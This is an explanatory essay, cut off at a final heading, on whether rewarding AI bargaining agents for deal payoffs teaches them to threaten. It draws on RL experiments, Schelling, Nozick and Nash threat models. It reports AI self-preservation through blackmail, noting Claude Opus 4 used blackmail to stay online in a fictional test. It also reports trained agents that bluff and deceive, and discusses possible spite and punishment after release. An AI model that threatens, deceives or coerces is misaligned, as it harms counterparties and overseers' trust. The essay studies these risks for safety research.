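# Whether optimizing AI agents for bargaining success teaches them to threaten

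## How AI agents are trained to bargain

An AI bargaining agent is a program that negotiates with a human or another program on behalf of a person or firm, over terms such as the price of a used bicycle or the length of a supply contract. Developers can train such an agent by rewarding it according to how good the deal is for the side it represents. One argument is that this will teach agents to threaten, because a threat that works improves the deal and the reward does not depend on how the agent got the deal.

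Such agents are already in use. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies whose agents negotiate contracts with suppliers. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user, as Constantin reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how an agent should press its client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026).

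### A negotiation in numbers

Suppose a seller has a lamp that cost 40 dollars, and a buyer has a budget of 60. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both of them better off than no sale. If they settle on 45, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 15. These gains are their payoffs; a payoff is a number that scores how good an outcome is for one party. At every price in the range the two payoffs add up to 20, and that 20 is the surplus, the total gain from reaching a deal. Haggling over the price moves surplus from one side to the other and leaves its size alone. (Negotiations over several issues are different. An employer who cares little about holidays can trade extra days off for a lower salary, and both sides may come out ahead.)

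A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. Here, the seller's is 40 and the buyer's is 60. Each side normally keeps this number to itself, and much of bargaining is guessing the other side's.

A second buyer now offers the seller 48 for the lamp. This offer gives the seller an outside option, something to fall back on if talks with the first buyer fail. The seller should no longer accept 45 from the first buyer, because the seller's reservation value has risen to 48. The disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the two parties receive if they reach no deal, changes from 0 for each to 8 for the seller and 0 for the first buyer. The surplus from a deal between them shrinks from 20 to 12.

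A second buyer gives the seller leverage, which is anything that improves a party's terms by making that party better off, or the other side worse off, if they reach no deal. The second buyer improves the seller's fallback and leaves the first buyer's unchanged.

### Copying people, prompting and reinforcement

Developers have built bargaining agents by imitation, by prompting a general language model, and by reinforcement learning on the result of the deal. Many agents combine these methods.

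Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce what people did or said in recorded examples. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of paid online workers divided books, hats and balls between them, and trained a small network to predict the conversations word by word. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily, partly because there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a counteroffer, so a model that picks likely words tends to accept. Imitation also makes models fairly honest. Most of the workers told the truth, as Lewis and colleagues point out, so the model gives deceptive lines a low probability even where they would get it a better deal.

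Prompting requires no bargaining data. The developer gives a general language model plain-language instructions about what the client wants, what the limits are and what manner to adopt. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell. Each employee was then represented in an office marketplace by an agent with instructions drawn from their interview. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

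Some of those employees had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the instruction had no statistically significant effect. *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up with books, again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. According to Colliander, agents told to be ruthless came out ahead by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

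The training these models have already had may explain such mild results. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that companies train assistants to be open and agreeable, and that these habits make them poor representatives. In their tests, leading models volunteered private information about the person they represented and gave up positions after little pushback.

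Reinforcement learning can change those habits by making actions more likely when they were followed by high reward. It usually starts with a model that has already learned to converse through imitation or general training. Lewis and colleagues used it after imitation, and the language-model experiments of 2026 start from a general assistant.

### One training episode

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mid-sized language model was trained as a buyer. The procedure is typical enough to follow from start to finish, with the lamp in place of one of the 802 training products.

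At the start of the episode, each agent gets a goal that the other can't see. The buyer gets a budget of 60, and the seller gets a cost of 40. Both get the list price and a description of the product.

The buyer and seller then take turns. On each of its turns, the buyer writes private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal move, such as offering a price, accepting one or quitting. The software deletes the reasoning before the seller's turn, so the buyer can plan without revealing its plans to the seller. It also checks the seller's replies and intercepts any that would set a price below cost. Without that check, the buyer might learn to profit from the seller's mistakes.

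The episode ends when the two agree, when one of them quits or when they run out of turns. Only then does the program calculate a score. For a completed purchase at price P, with the buyer's budget B above the seller's cost C, the score is

R = (B − P) / (B − C)

which is the buyer's share of the surplus. Buying the lamp at 45 scores 15/20, or 0.75. Buying it at 40 scores 1, buying it at 60 scores 0, and failing to agree also scores 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the episode stops with a score of −1. Some episodes pair a budget with a higher cost, so that no price suits both parties. Any purchase then earns a negative score, and the buyer does best to walk away.

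In the last step, the training method updates the model by comparing several attempts. Suppose three attempts to buy the lamp end in purchases at 45, 50 and 55, and a fourth ends without a deal. Their scores are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the average is 0.375. The update makes what the buyer wrote in the two above-average attempts more likely and what it wrote in the other two less likely, with the largest adjustments for the scores furthest from the average. Because the single score applies to the whole attempt, the update reinforces a pointless remark in a dialogue that ended well as much as the offer that secured the deal.

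Training over many episodes has a large effect. One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and immediately raised its offer to $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, told the seller it could go no higher, and got the product for $30. Across the test products, the buyer's average share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%.

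Other experiments also reward the agent for its own gains but calculate the score differently. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller that faces several buyers and rewards it according to its profit. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), the seller bargains over contracts with seven to ten issues. It receives its own payoff when a deal closes and a fixed penalty when none does, which makes holding out riskier than in the lamp example. Hua and colleagues include fairness in the score for their games of dividing goods. They work out an efficient division in which neither side would prefer the other's bundle, where one exists, and scale the score around it. The score still rises with every gain for the agent's own side, and the fair division affects only how steeply it rises.

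### The practice partner

In each training episode, the agent needs a partner to bargain with. In self-play, it negotiates against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents can improve along with it. The alternative is a fixed partner, a model that the developers have stopped updating.

When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the agents' language drifted away from human language. They instead used a fixed partner, the imitation-trained model, and gave the learning agent more imitation training after every four reinforcement updates. They called this self-play because both agents had started as the same model, and researchers still use the term loosely. Language-model experiments often use fixed partners too. Liu and colleagues did so to isolate changes in the buyer, and the buyer in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* is a prompted language model with no reward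 of its own.

The choice of training partner could matter a good deal to whether an agent learns to threaten. A fixed partner that gives in to a threat early in training will still give in to it at the end, so the agent can keep collecting the reward. A partner that is also learning may stop giving in, and may also start making threats itself.

### What the score leaves out

The formula for the buyer's score includes only a budget, a cost and a price. Buying the lamp at 45 scores 0.75 whether the buyer made ten patient counteroffers, lied about the budget or threatened to ruin the seller's reputation. Liu and colleagues added penalties for breaking format rules and price limits, but a threatening message can comply with both.

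Training on such a score does not necessarily produce threats. The score does not directly reward either threats or courtesy, and courtesy may raise it more. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which, Colliander reports, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. If the same were true against the partners an agent trains with, rewarding its payoff would push it toward warmth. Settling the question therefore requires testing whether an agent trained on its payoff threatens more often than the same model did before that training, and whether it does so because threats raised its score.

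Evidence on this is easy to misread, because training on payoffs can change an agent's conduct in other ways that also look ruthless.

The agent may bargain harder without lying or threatening anyone. For example, a lamp buyer might open at $20, concede a dollar at a time and be ready to leave without the lamp. The $10 opening offer in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is another example.

An agent trained to bargain may also deceive. When the trained buyer said it could go no higher than $30, it had another $26 in its budget. This was a bluff, a false statement about one's limits, options or intentions, made to get better terms. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues reported that their agents had similarly "learnt to deceive", feigning interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could later give them up as a concession.

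A threat is, roughly, a statement that the speaker will make the other party worse off unless it gives way. An example is "Sell me the lamp for 42 or I will fill your shop's page with one-star reviews." The low opening offer and the bluff about the budget contain no such statement.

Prices and surplus shares can show that an agent gets better terms, but not how it gets them. To find deception, a researcher has to compare the agent's messages with the private numbers it was given. To find threats, the researcher has to read the messages for a stated harm and the condition attached to it, then check where the threat came from. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their buyer against a seller instructed to use threats and harsh language. That seller's threats are evidence of what a model does when told to threaten, but little evidence of what a payoff reward teaches. Deception and threats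 can also overlap, since a buyer who threatens to write negative reviews without intending to is bluffing. If the buyer meant the threat, a test for lies would miss it because the buyer said nothing false.

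## Telling a threat from the use of an outside option

"Pay me 50 for the lamp or I'll sell it to someone else" and "Sell me the lamp for 42 or I will fill your shop's page with one-star reviews" have the same form. Each speaker says what they will do if the other party refuses. Most people would call only the demand about reviews a threat, but the difference is hard to define, and economists and philosophers have defined it in different ways. Under a loose definition, an agent that had learned to mention its other buyers would count as having learned to threaten.

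### Would the speaker want to do it anyway?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) says a speaker makes a threat when they announce an act they "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. One of his examples is a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents in wages. Strikers lose pay, so once the employer has refused, the workers would do better to stay at work. The threat helps them only if it persuades the employer not to refuse.

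Schelling prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway. Telling trespassers that you will call the police is a warning, because you would have good reason to call, whereas telling them that you will shoot is a threat. A believable warning can help both sides. For example, if a firm's rival knows that the firm would match any price cut, both can avoid a price war.

A threat is harder to make believable than a plan to take an outside option, because the listener can see that the speaker would rather not carry it out. The speaker has to commit to it, for example by staking their reputation on following through or by handing the decision to someone who would not be harmed by the act. The speaker can also bluff by pretending that the act would do them little harm.

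Many threats also need a promise to hold off if the other party complies. Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, needed whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner but fears being identified, and the prisoner has no convincing way to promise silence.

Commitments complicate the definition. Suppose the lamp buyer signs a contract to pay a friend $100 if the seller refuses and the buyer then fails to post the reviews. The buyer now wants to post them after a refusal, so the statement to the seller looks like a warning. Schelling calls such a message "in effect" a warning because the contract has changed the speaker's incentives. To count such cases as threats, the definition has to depend on what the speaker wanted before making the commitment. The same applies to a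 program with fixed instructions to sue after every refusal, because its client may have written them only to frighten people.

A speaker's reason for announcing an act can differ from the reason for the act itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the example of an employer who says that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout on Nozick's work, sets out four versions. If the employer would rather stay open, or doesn't care either way, and makes the announcement to sway the vote, it is a threat. If the employer would rather close and speaks only to inform the workers, it is a warning. In the disputed version, the employer would rather close but makes the announcement to sway the vote. Nozick leans toward calling this a warning, because the decision to close was not meant to make a union less attractive.

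Negotiators usually mention outside options they would really take, and mention them to get better terms, as when a seller tells one buyer about another to get a higher price. It is disputed whether such a statement is a threat. If wanting to influence the other side were enough to make it one, every mention of a competing offer would be a threat.

### Worse off than what?

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" shifted attention from the speaker to the listener. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held that one person coerces another if the first credibly announces a consequence that makes some action less attractive, and the second avoids the action at least partly to escape that consequence. Coercion in this sense has to succeed, so if the lamp seller ignores the buyer's talk of bad reviews, the buyer has made a threat but has not coerced anyone.

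On this approach, a threat proposes to make the listener worse off, and an offer does not. To tell which is which, one compares the outcome the listener likes less with a baseline, the situation the listener would otherwise be in. A robber's victim would normally keep both wallet and health, so being hurt for keeping the wallet is worse than the baseline. A customer who turns down a holiday package goes without a free holiday, but that is normal, so the customer is no worse off. In the encyclopedia's example, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

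Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but his own example shows that this baseline can be ambiguous. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the listener would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat.

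Judging an offer against what the listener expected also causes difficulties in ordinary commerce. A shop that raises its prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, yet it is only making a poorer offer. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work, Frankfurt raised this objection and proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which is close to how the listener would have fared without the speaker.

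Schelling takes an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner and has no interest in torturing him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo threatens to have him tortured unless she sleeps with him. She would have been better off not coming. A lamp buyer who loses to a higher bidder, by contrast, has wasted some time but is otherwise as well off as if the seller had never advertised.

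Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, which draws on American court decisions about contracts, plea bargains and blackmail, uses an openly moral baseline. In it, a proposal is a threat if the speaker will respond to refusal by making the listener worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. The threat coerces only if the listener has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though the same threat would not excuse committing a murder.

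This handles the second buyer easily, since the first buyer has no right to the lamp. But people have to agree on rights before they can agree on what counts as a threat. Accounts like Wertheimer's also have trouble with justified coercion, such as a state's threat to imprison thieves. Rights may not be the only moral consideration, either. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, the philosopher David Zimmerman notes that some who favour a moral baseline would also want it to reflect what produces the most benefit overall.

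### Six hard cases

The table applies three tests to six statements. Schelling's definition gives a willingness test, which checks whether the speaker would want to do the act anyway if the talks failed. The subtraction baseline suggests an absence test, which checks whether the act would leave the other party worse off than if the speaker had never appeared. A truth test checks whether the statement is a bluff. In the lamp cases, the seller's cost is 40 and the first buyer has offered 45.

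| Statement | Would the speaker want to do it anyway? | Would the other party be worse off than if the speaker had never appeared? | When is it a bluff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have another buyer at 50", when the buyer exists | Yes | No | Not a bluff |
| The same sentence, when there is no other buyer | No, since selling at 45 beats keeping the lamp | No | Always |
| "Raise our pay or we strike" | Often not, since strikers lose wages | Depends on whom else the employer could have hired | If the workers would stay at work |
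| "Pay what you owe me or I'll sue" | Yes, if the likely award exceeds the cost | Yes, at least by the cost of defending the suit | If the creditor would drop the matter |
| "Refund me or I'll post a bad review" | Depends on how angry the customer is | Yes, if the review drives away business | If the customer wouldn't bother |
| "Pay more or I stop deliveries", from a sole supplier | Not if it would lose profitable sales | Depends on whether the customer would have found another supplier | If the supplier would keep delivering |

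The invented second buyer shows why willingness is too broad a test to use alone. If the first buyer won't go above 45, the seller would gain 5 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The seller would therefore prefer not to walk away, which fits Schelling's description of a threat. But walking away leaves the buyer no worse off than before the two met. If such refusals counted as threats, so would most hard bargaining, including the false $30 limit claimed by the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained. Schelling also generally treats a fixed final offer as an ordinary commitment, and reserves "threat" for a commitment about how the speaker will respond to what the other party does.

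With the lawsuit, the tests can disagree the other way round. Suppose a creditor is owed $500 and a suit would cost $200. The creditor would gain $300 by suing, so "pay or I'll sue" is a warning on the willingness test, even though the suit would leave the debtor worse off than if the creditor had never appeared. On Wertheimer's account it isn't a threat either, because the debtor ought to pay. If the suit would cost $800, the creditor would lose money by suing, and the same words become a threat in Schelling's sense. But reputation can turn them back into a warning, because a suit that loses money on its own may still be worth bringing. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten suit more effectively than a private citizen because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents.

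Telling a restaurant that you will post a bad review can be a warning or something close to blackmail. A diner who is furious about the food may want to publish an honest account whatever the restaurant does. Another diner may not care about the food but demand $200 to keep quiet. Publishing that review would still be legal, so the philosopher Mitchell Berman's view, that a threat is wrongful if carrying it out would be wrongful, has trouble explaining what is wrong with the demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen White thinks the speaker wrongs the listener by making them responsible for preventing something that should not have been their burden. The lamp buyer's one-star reviews are an easier case, because they would be false and would hurt the shop, and the buyer has no reason to write them except to put pressure on it.

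The sole supplier is the hardest of the six, because "never appeared" can mean two things. Suppose a manufacturer has designed its pumps around a valve that only one firm makes. If that firm had never existed, the manufacturer might have designed the pumps around a different valve and be doing well, or it might never have made pumps at all. Losing the supply of valves leaves the manufacturer worse off than in the first scenario, but possibly no worse off than in the second.

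Philosophers who disagree about coercive offers would ask different questions about the valve. Zimmerman would want to know whether the supplier had blocked the alternatives. The encyclopedia explains Zimmerman's view with the case of an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat. Joan McGregor would look at the balance of power. For McGregor, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker has no alternative and the stronger controls whether the weaker suffers some serious harm and takes advantage of this. A supplier could meet those conditions without having caused the dependence. Wertheimer would probably start with the contract.

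The truth test is independent of the other two tests. A threat can be sincere or a bluff, and a seller who invents a rival bid deceives the buyer without threatening anything.

The willingness and absence tests work best together for studying bargaining agents. A message is clearly a threat if the speaker proposes an act that would leave the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, and that the speaker would otherwise have no reason to carry out. Taking a better offer elsewhere is clearly not a threat. A stubborn refusal to deal is a commitment if the speaker is bound by it, and a bluff if the speaker would give way. Strikes and supply cut-offs may fall between threats and the use of an outside option, so researchers would do better to count them separately.

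### When an outside option changes the price

Even a real outside option may give a party less leverage than it seems to. Economists had often used outside options as the disagreement point in the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that point. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called this treatment naive in *An outside option experiment* and compared it with a prediction from a model of the bargaining process, in which an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it.

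The lamp example shows how much the two predictions can differ. With no second buyer, two equally placed bargainers would split the surplus of 20 and settle at 50. If a second buyer offers 48, then on the conventional calculation the seller gets the 8 available from that buyer plus half of the remaining surplus of 12, for a total gain of 14 and a price of 54.

In the strategic model the price stays at 50. The seller already expects to gain 10 from the first buyer and would gain only 8 by leaving, so the first buyer has no reason to fear that the seller will leave. If the second buyer offers 54, the seller would gain 14 by leaving, so the first buyer has to match the offer and the price rises to 54. The conventional calculation would give a price of 57.

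Binmore and colleagues tested the two predictions in an experiment, and theirs did well compared with the conventional one. An outside option acted more like a minimum for a bargainer's share than like an extra amount given to the bargainer before the split.

Given this result, the willingness test should check whether the speaker would break off the talks in order to do the act, not only whether they would do it once the talks were over. Suppose a seller says, "Give me 54 or I'll sell to the person who offered 48." The offer of 48 is real, and the seller would accept it if the talks had already collapsed. But the seller would not end the talks while a price of 50 was still available, so they are bluffing about being ready to leave.

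An agent that mentions such an offer and gets 54 has therefore profited from the buyer's belief that it was ready to leave. A researcher who knew only that the offer was genuine would miss the bluff.

### Programs with threats built in

Researchers built threats into negotiating programs decades before anyone trained a language model to bargain. *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985) dealt with deadlocked labour disputes. That line of research led to PERSUADER, a program for labour negotiations, which *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) used to model how arguments change negotiators' beliefs and behaviour. A persuader in such a dispute can show that a proposal would advance the other side's goals, or that refusing it would put those goals at risk. The second kind of argument covers both threats and warnings.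 For example, a mediator who points out that high wages could close a plant is warning of a closure, not threatening to carry it out.

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, explicitly represented threats in a formal language. They imagine two robots on Mars, each pursuing its own goals. The first robot asks the second to dig for a mineral and, when the second refuses, threatens to break its antenna. The first could instead promise to help move the second's equipment tomorrow. The threatened robot has to consider how credible the other is and how much it needs its own antenna.

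In their language, a message can be a request, a response or a declaration, and a request can carry an argument. One example has agent *a* asking to use agent *b*'s printer and threatening to break it otherwise. Slightly simplified, the message is

Request(*b* shares the printer, if *b* does not share it → *a* breaks it)

The part after the comma is the argument. If "*a* breaks it" became "*a* uses another printer", the message would have the same form but would describe an outside option. A program needs information about how the act would affect *b* to tell the two apart. Kraus and colleagues give agents a model of each other's goals, and a threat is effective when it endangers a goal that matters to the listener.

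Later work added rules for choosing among such arguments. In *Persuasive negotiation for autonomous agents*, Ramchurn and colleagues describe agents that back up their proposals with threats, rewards or appeals. The agents use a decision model to choose which kind to send in a given situation and to weigh those they receive. The researchers tested the model and found it effective.

Threats are easy to count in these programs because the sender selects them from a list of available moves. But the programs offer little evidence about whether rewarding agents for their payoffs teaches them to threaten, since the designers supplied the threats and the rules for using them.

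Other bargaining programs, such as the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues, have a reservation value but no move for threatening. A seller in a market with several buyers also has an outside option, since it can sell to another buyer. If these agents could exchange only prices, the worst they could do to each other would be to hold out or leave. Language-model agents write free text alongside their formal moves, so any threat has to be found in that text.

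### What a program needs to know to label a threat

The wording alone is often not enough to identify a threat. In an example that Nozick discussed, someone shouts, "One more step, and you are dead!" This is a threat if the speaker is holding a gun, but a warning if the speaker has seen a rock about to fall. A program that searches for conditional phrasing, such as "if", "unless" or "or else", would flag the shout in both cases. It would also flag "or I'll sell it to someone else", which refers to an outside option, and it could miss a threat that states no condition, such as "I'd hate for your other customers to hear about this".

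To apply the absence test, the program needs the payoff the listener would have received without the speaker. In a simulated sale this is usually simple, because a buyer with no other seller receives 0 without a deal. An act that would push the buyer below 0 goes beyond refusing to trade. In a long relationship, such as the one between the valve supplier and the pump manufacturer, someone has to choose a starting point and write it into the labelling instructions.

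To apply the willingness test, a labeller needs to know the speaker's own payoffs, including what the speaker would gain by breaking off the talks. For example, a labeller who sees a seller's cost and competing offers can work out whether leaving would make sense. To check for bluffs, the labeller needs the same private numbers and, if the statement is about a future act, some evidence of whether the agent would do it. Some agents write private reasoning before each message, which could provide clues but doesn't prove what the agent would have done.

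Recording these answers separately is better than giving each message a single label. "I have another buyer at 50" would then be recorded as a conditional refusal that causes no further harm, with a separate entry for whether the buyer exists. If training made the agent invent more buyers, recorded deception would increase but recorded threats would not.

Messages about acts outside the simulation are still hard to classify. The training episodes for the lamp buyer contain no review page, and both agents' scores are settled once the talks end. If the buyer says it will post one-star reviews, it never has to do so, and posting them would not lower either agent's score. A labeller can still call the message a threat, because it would be one between people, but the payoffs give no basis for saying whether the buyer would prefer to post the reviews.

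## How a payoff reward could select threats

In training, a lamp seller may lower its price in response to an empty threat of bad reviews. Training would make such threats more common only if five things are true:

- The agent has some way to make a threat.
- The model occasionally makes one before training has rewarded it for doing so.
- Its training partner gives way often enough to make the threat worth the risk.
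- The reward for the better deal reaches the message that brought it about.
- The score takes nothing off for harm to the other party or for lost trust.

A related argument concerns spite, a desire to frustrate what others want for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that training could favour spite because it works as a "commitment device". Other agents comply with a spiteful agent's demands because they believe it will accept large losses in a conflict, so the spiteful agent scores better. This argument is about a lasting motive, but an agent could also learn that certain sentences lower prices without acquiring any wish to hurt anyone.

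An earlier research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), leaves open whether training agents together will teach them to punish unfairness even when doing so lowers their own payoff, and whether the usual searches for bad behaviour would uncover a tendency to make destructive threats.

### Where the first threat comes from

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) reports that trained agents sometimes used "non-credible threats" to force fairer results. But Chang trained the agents only to make and accept offers, so the worst they could do was refuse. A threat to refuse is closer to a commitment or a bluff than to a threat of further harm.

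Language models can threaten any action they can describe. Outside a simulation, an agent with access to email or the web may also be able to carry out its threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the examples of revealing a person's private information and hacking another AI system to limit its resources.

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a model threatens in one attempt in a thousand and the training method compares eight attempts at a time. About 0.8 per cent of the comparisons would then include a threat, or about 80 in a run of 10,000. That could be enough for training to start making threats more frequent, if the threats worked.

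General training makes assistants agreeable, but they can still make threats in some situations. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to stay online in a fictional test, and Anthropic attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. The test was about being shut down, so it doesn't measure how often the same model would threaten a seller while bargaining.

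### Nash's model of threats

The original Nash bargaining solution takes the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended it to cases where the parties can influence that point by threatening each other. Each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, these choices together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then receive the payoffs the Nash solution gives for it.

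Suppose A and B have 10 to divide, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. Now suppose A can commit to an act that would cost A 1 and B 4 if there is no deal. The disagreement point becomes (−1, −4). Together the parties would have −5 without a deal and 10 with one, so a deal is worth 15 to them. Each gets half of that on top of its disagreement payoff:

A: −1 + 7.5 = 6.5

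B: −4 + 7.5 = 3.5

More generally, if the disagreement payoffs are a for A and b for B, A receives 5 + (a − b)/2. A threat therefore raises A's payoff by half the difference between B's loss and A's loss if the act were carried out. Here that is half of 3, or 1.5. Threatening an act that would hurt A more than B would reduce A's payoff.

B may also be able to threaten A by committing to an act that would lower B's payoff by 1 and A's by 4. If both make their threats, the disagreement point is (−5, −5) and each again gets 5. Neither gains by dropping its threat alone, because it would then get only 3.5. Two agents trained against each other could therefore both learn to threaten while their average payoffs stayed the same. A researcher who looked only at prices would not notice the threats until talks broke down, when each side would lose 5 instead of getting 0.

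An outside option can have the same effect on the deal as A's threat. If A has no threat but could get 3 elsewhere, the disagreement point is (3, 0) and a deal adds 7. A gets 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, and B again gets 3.5. (In the strategic model that Binmore and colleagues tested, an option worth 3 would change nothing, because A already expects 5.)

An agent rewarded for its payoff scores 6.5 whether it bargains with the outside option or the threat, so the reward does not favor the outside option. The payoffs differ only when talks fail, because A then gets 3 from the outside option but loses 1 by carrying out the threat. If the agent's partner always settles, this difference never affects training.

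### How often the partner has to give way

The parties in Nash's model always reach a deal, so A never has to pay for its threat. A partner in training may refuse. If A then carries out the threat, and q is the chance that B gives way, A's average payoff from threatening is

6.5q − 1(1 − q)

Threatening has a higher expected payoff for A than the even split of 5 only when q, the probability that the threat succeeds, is greater than (5 + 1)/(6.5 + 1), or 80 per cent. A single refusal leaves A 6 worse off than an even split would, and A needs four successful threats, which gain 1.5 each, to make up for it.

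The answer changes a great deal with what follows a refusal:

| What happens if B refuses | A's average payoff after a refusal | How often B must give way for the threat to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A carries out the threat | −1 | More than 80% |
| The talks end and A does nothing | 0 | More than 77% |
| The talks resume nine times in ten and otherwise end | 4.5 | More than 25% |
| The talks always resume and end in an even split | 5 | Any chance at all |

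Training by simulated conversation tends to fall near the bottom of this table. The lamp buyer cannot post reviews, so a refused threat does not directly reduce its payoff, and the buyer can make another offer. Its main risk is that the seller quits.

A threatener with no good deal to lose can gain from a threat even if the target is less likely to give in. In an example from Clifton, a threatener gains 5 if the target gives in, loses 2 if it has to carry out the threat, and gets 0 if it makes no threat. Threatening raises its expected payoff if the target gives in more than 2/7 of the time, or about 29 per cent. A, by contrast, risks an almost certain 5 to gain another 1.5. Training environments are therefore less likely to encourage threats that lower the agent's payoff if carried out when ordinary bargaining already gives good results than when the agent has little to offer.

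### Whether the threat is credible

Nash assumed that the parties would be bound by their threats. Suppose instead that A isn't bound, and that B's refusal ends the talks. After a refusal, A would get −1 by carrying out the threat and 0 by doing nothing. B can work this out and refuse, and if A expects this, it has no reason to threaten.

The economist Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfect equilibrium excludes any plan that a party would abandon when the time came to act on it. Clifton explains that a one-off threat fails this test if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, unless the threatener has committed to it.

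*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) shows how a party can make such a commitment. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a binding bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller can believe the buyer's refusal to go above $16,000. The buyer commits only to refusing and doesn't threaten harm, but a similar bet could make a threat credible. The buyer forfeits nothing if the seller gives way, and Schelling likewise writes of threats that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

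Commitments can also conflict. Schelling imagines two parties bargaining by letter, where each offer becomes binding when signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be stuck with incompatible demands. Clifton worries about a similar race between AI systems, where each has a reason to commit first.

Software may make commitments easier. Schelling observed that a negotiator gains power from having instructions that are hard to change, provided the other side can see them. A program would meet these conditions if the other side could inspect its instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts that assistants better able to commit credibly will more often get their way, possibly at other people's expense. In its example, commitments by Rita's assistant leave Robert with fewer options. A fixed demand could limit his options, as could a threat of harm.

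Repeated dealings can also make threats credible, because a party that carries out one threat can persuade the other to take its next one seriously. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, analyse parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can make contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off model. The effect is weaker when the parties know which deal will be their last. A threat in that deal is a one-off threat, and Selten pointed out that the same reasoning then extends backwards to every earlier deal.

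An agent trained on one-off deals has no reputation to build. Carrying out a threat after the other side refuses lowers its score, because the benefit would come in later deals that the score doesn't include. To teach an agent to punish for the sake of its reputation, the reward would have to cover several deals with a partner that remembers them.

But a language model used as a training partner might give in to a threat that the speaker has no means of carrying out, or one that would leave the speaker worse off if carried out. The reward depends on whether the partner gives in, even if giving in is a mistake. A threat's lack of credibility therefore does little to prevent training from rewarding it when the partner is easily intimidated.

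### A partner that learns

If B is also learning, whether it learns to give way depends on what A does after a refusal. If A's threats are empty and talks resume, B gets 3.5 by giving way and 5 by refusing. B's training therefore favours refusal, and the threats stop raising A's payoff. If A carries out its threats, refusing gets B −4 instead of 5, so B learns to give way.

A's reward also discourages it from carrying out the threat, because once B has refused, A gets −1 by following through and 5 by going back to an even split. The result may depend on which agent learns faster. B can learn to refuse if A stops following through first. But if B learns to give way first, refusals become rare, so A is rarely penalized for punishing them and remains willing to do it.

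Macé and colleagues identify this problem in multi-agent training. Suppose agents come to cooperate because each would punish any defection forever, a rule known as a grim trigger. As long as no agent defects, none carries out the punishment, so training doesn't select against its harshness. A bargaining agent trained this way might carry out a threat for the first time after release, against a customer who had never learned to give way.

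### From the final score back to the message

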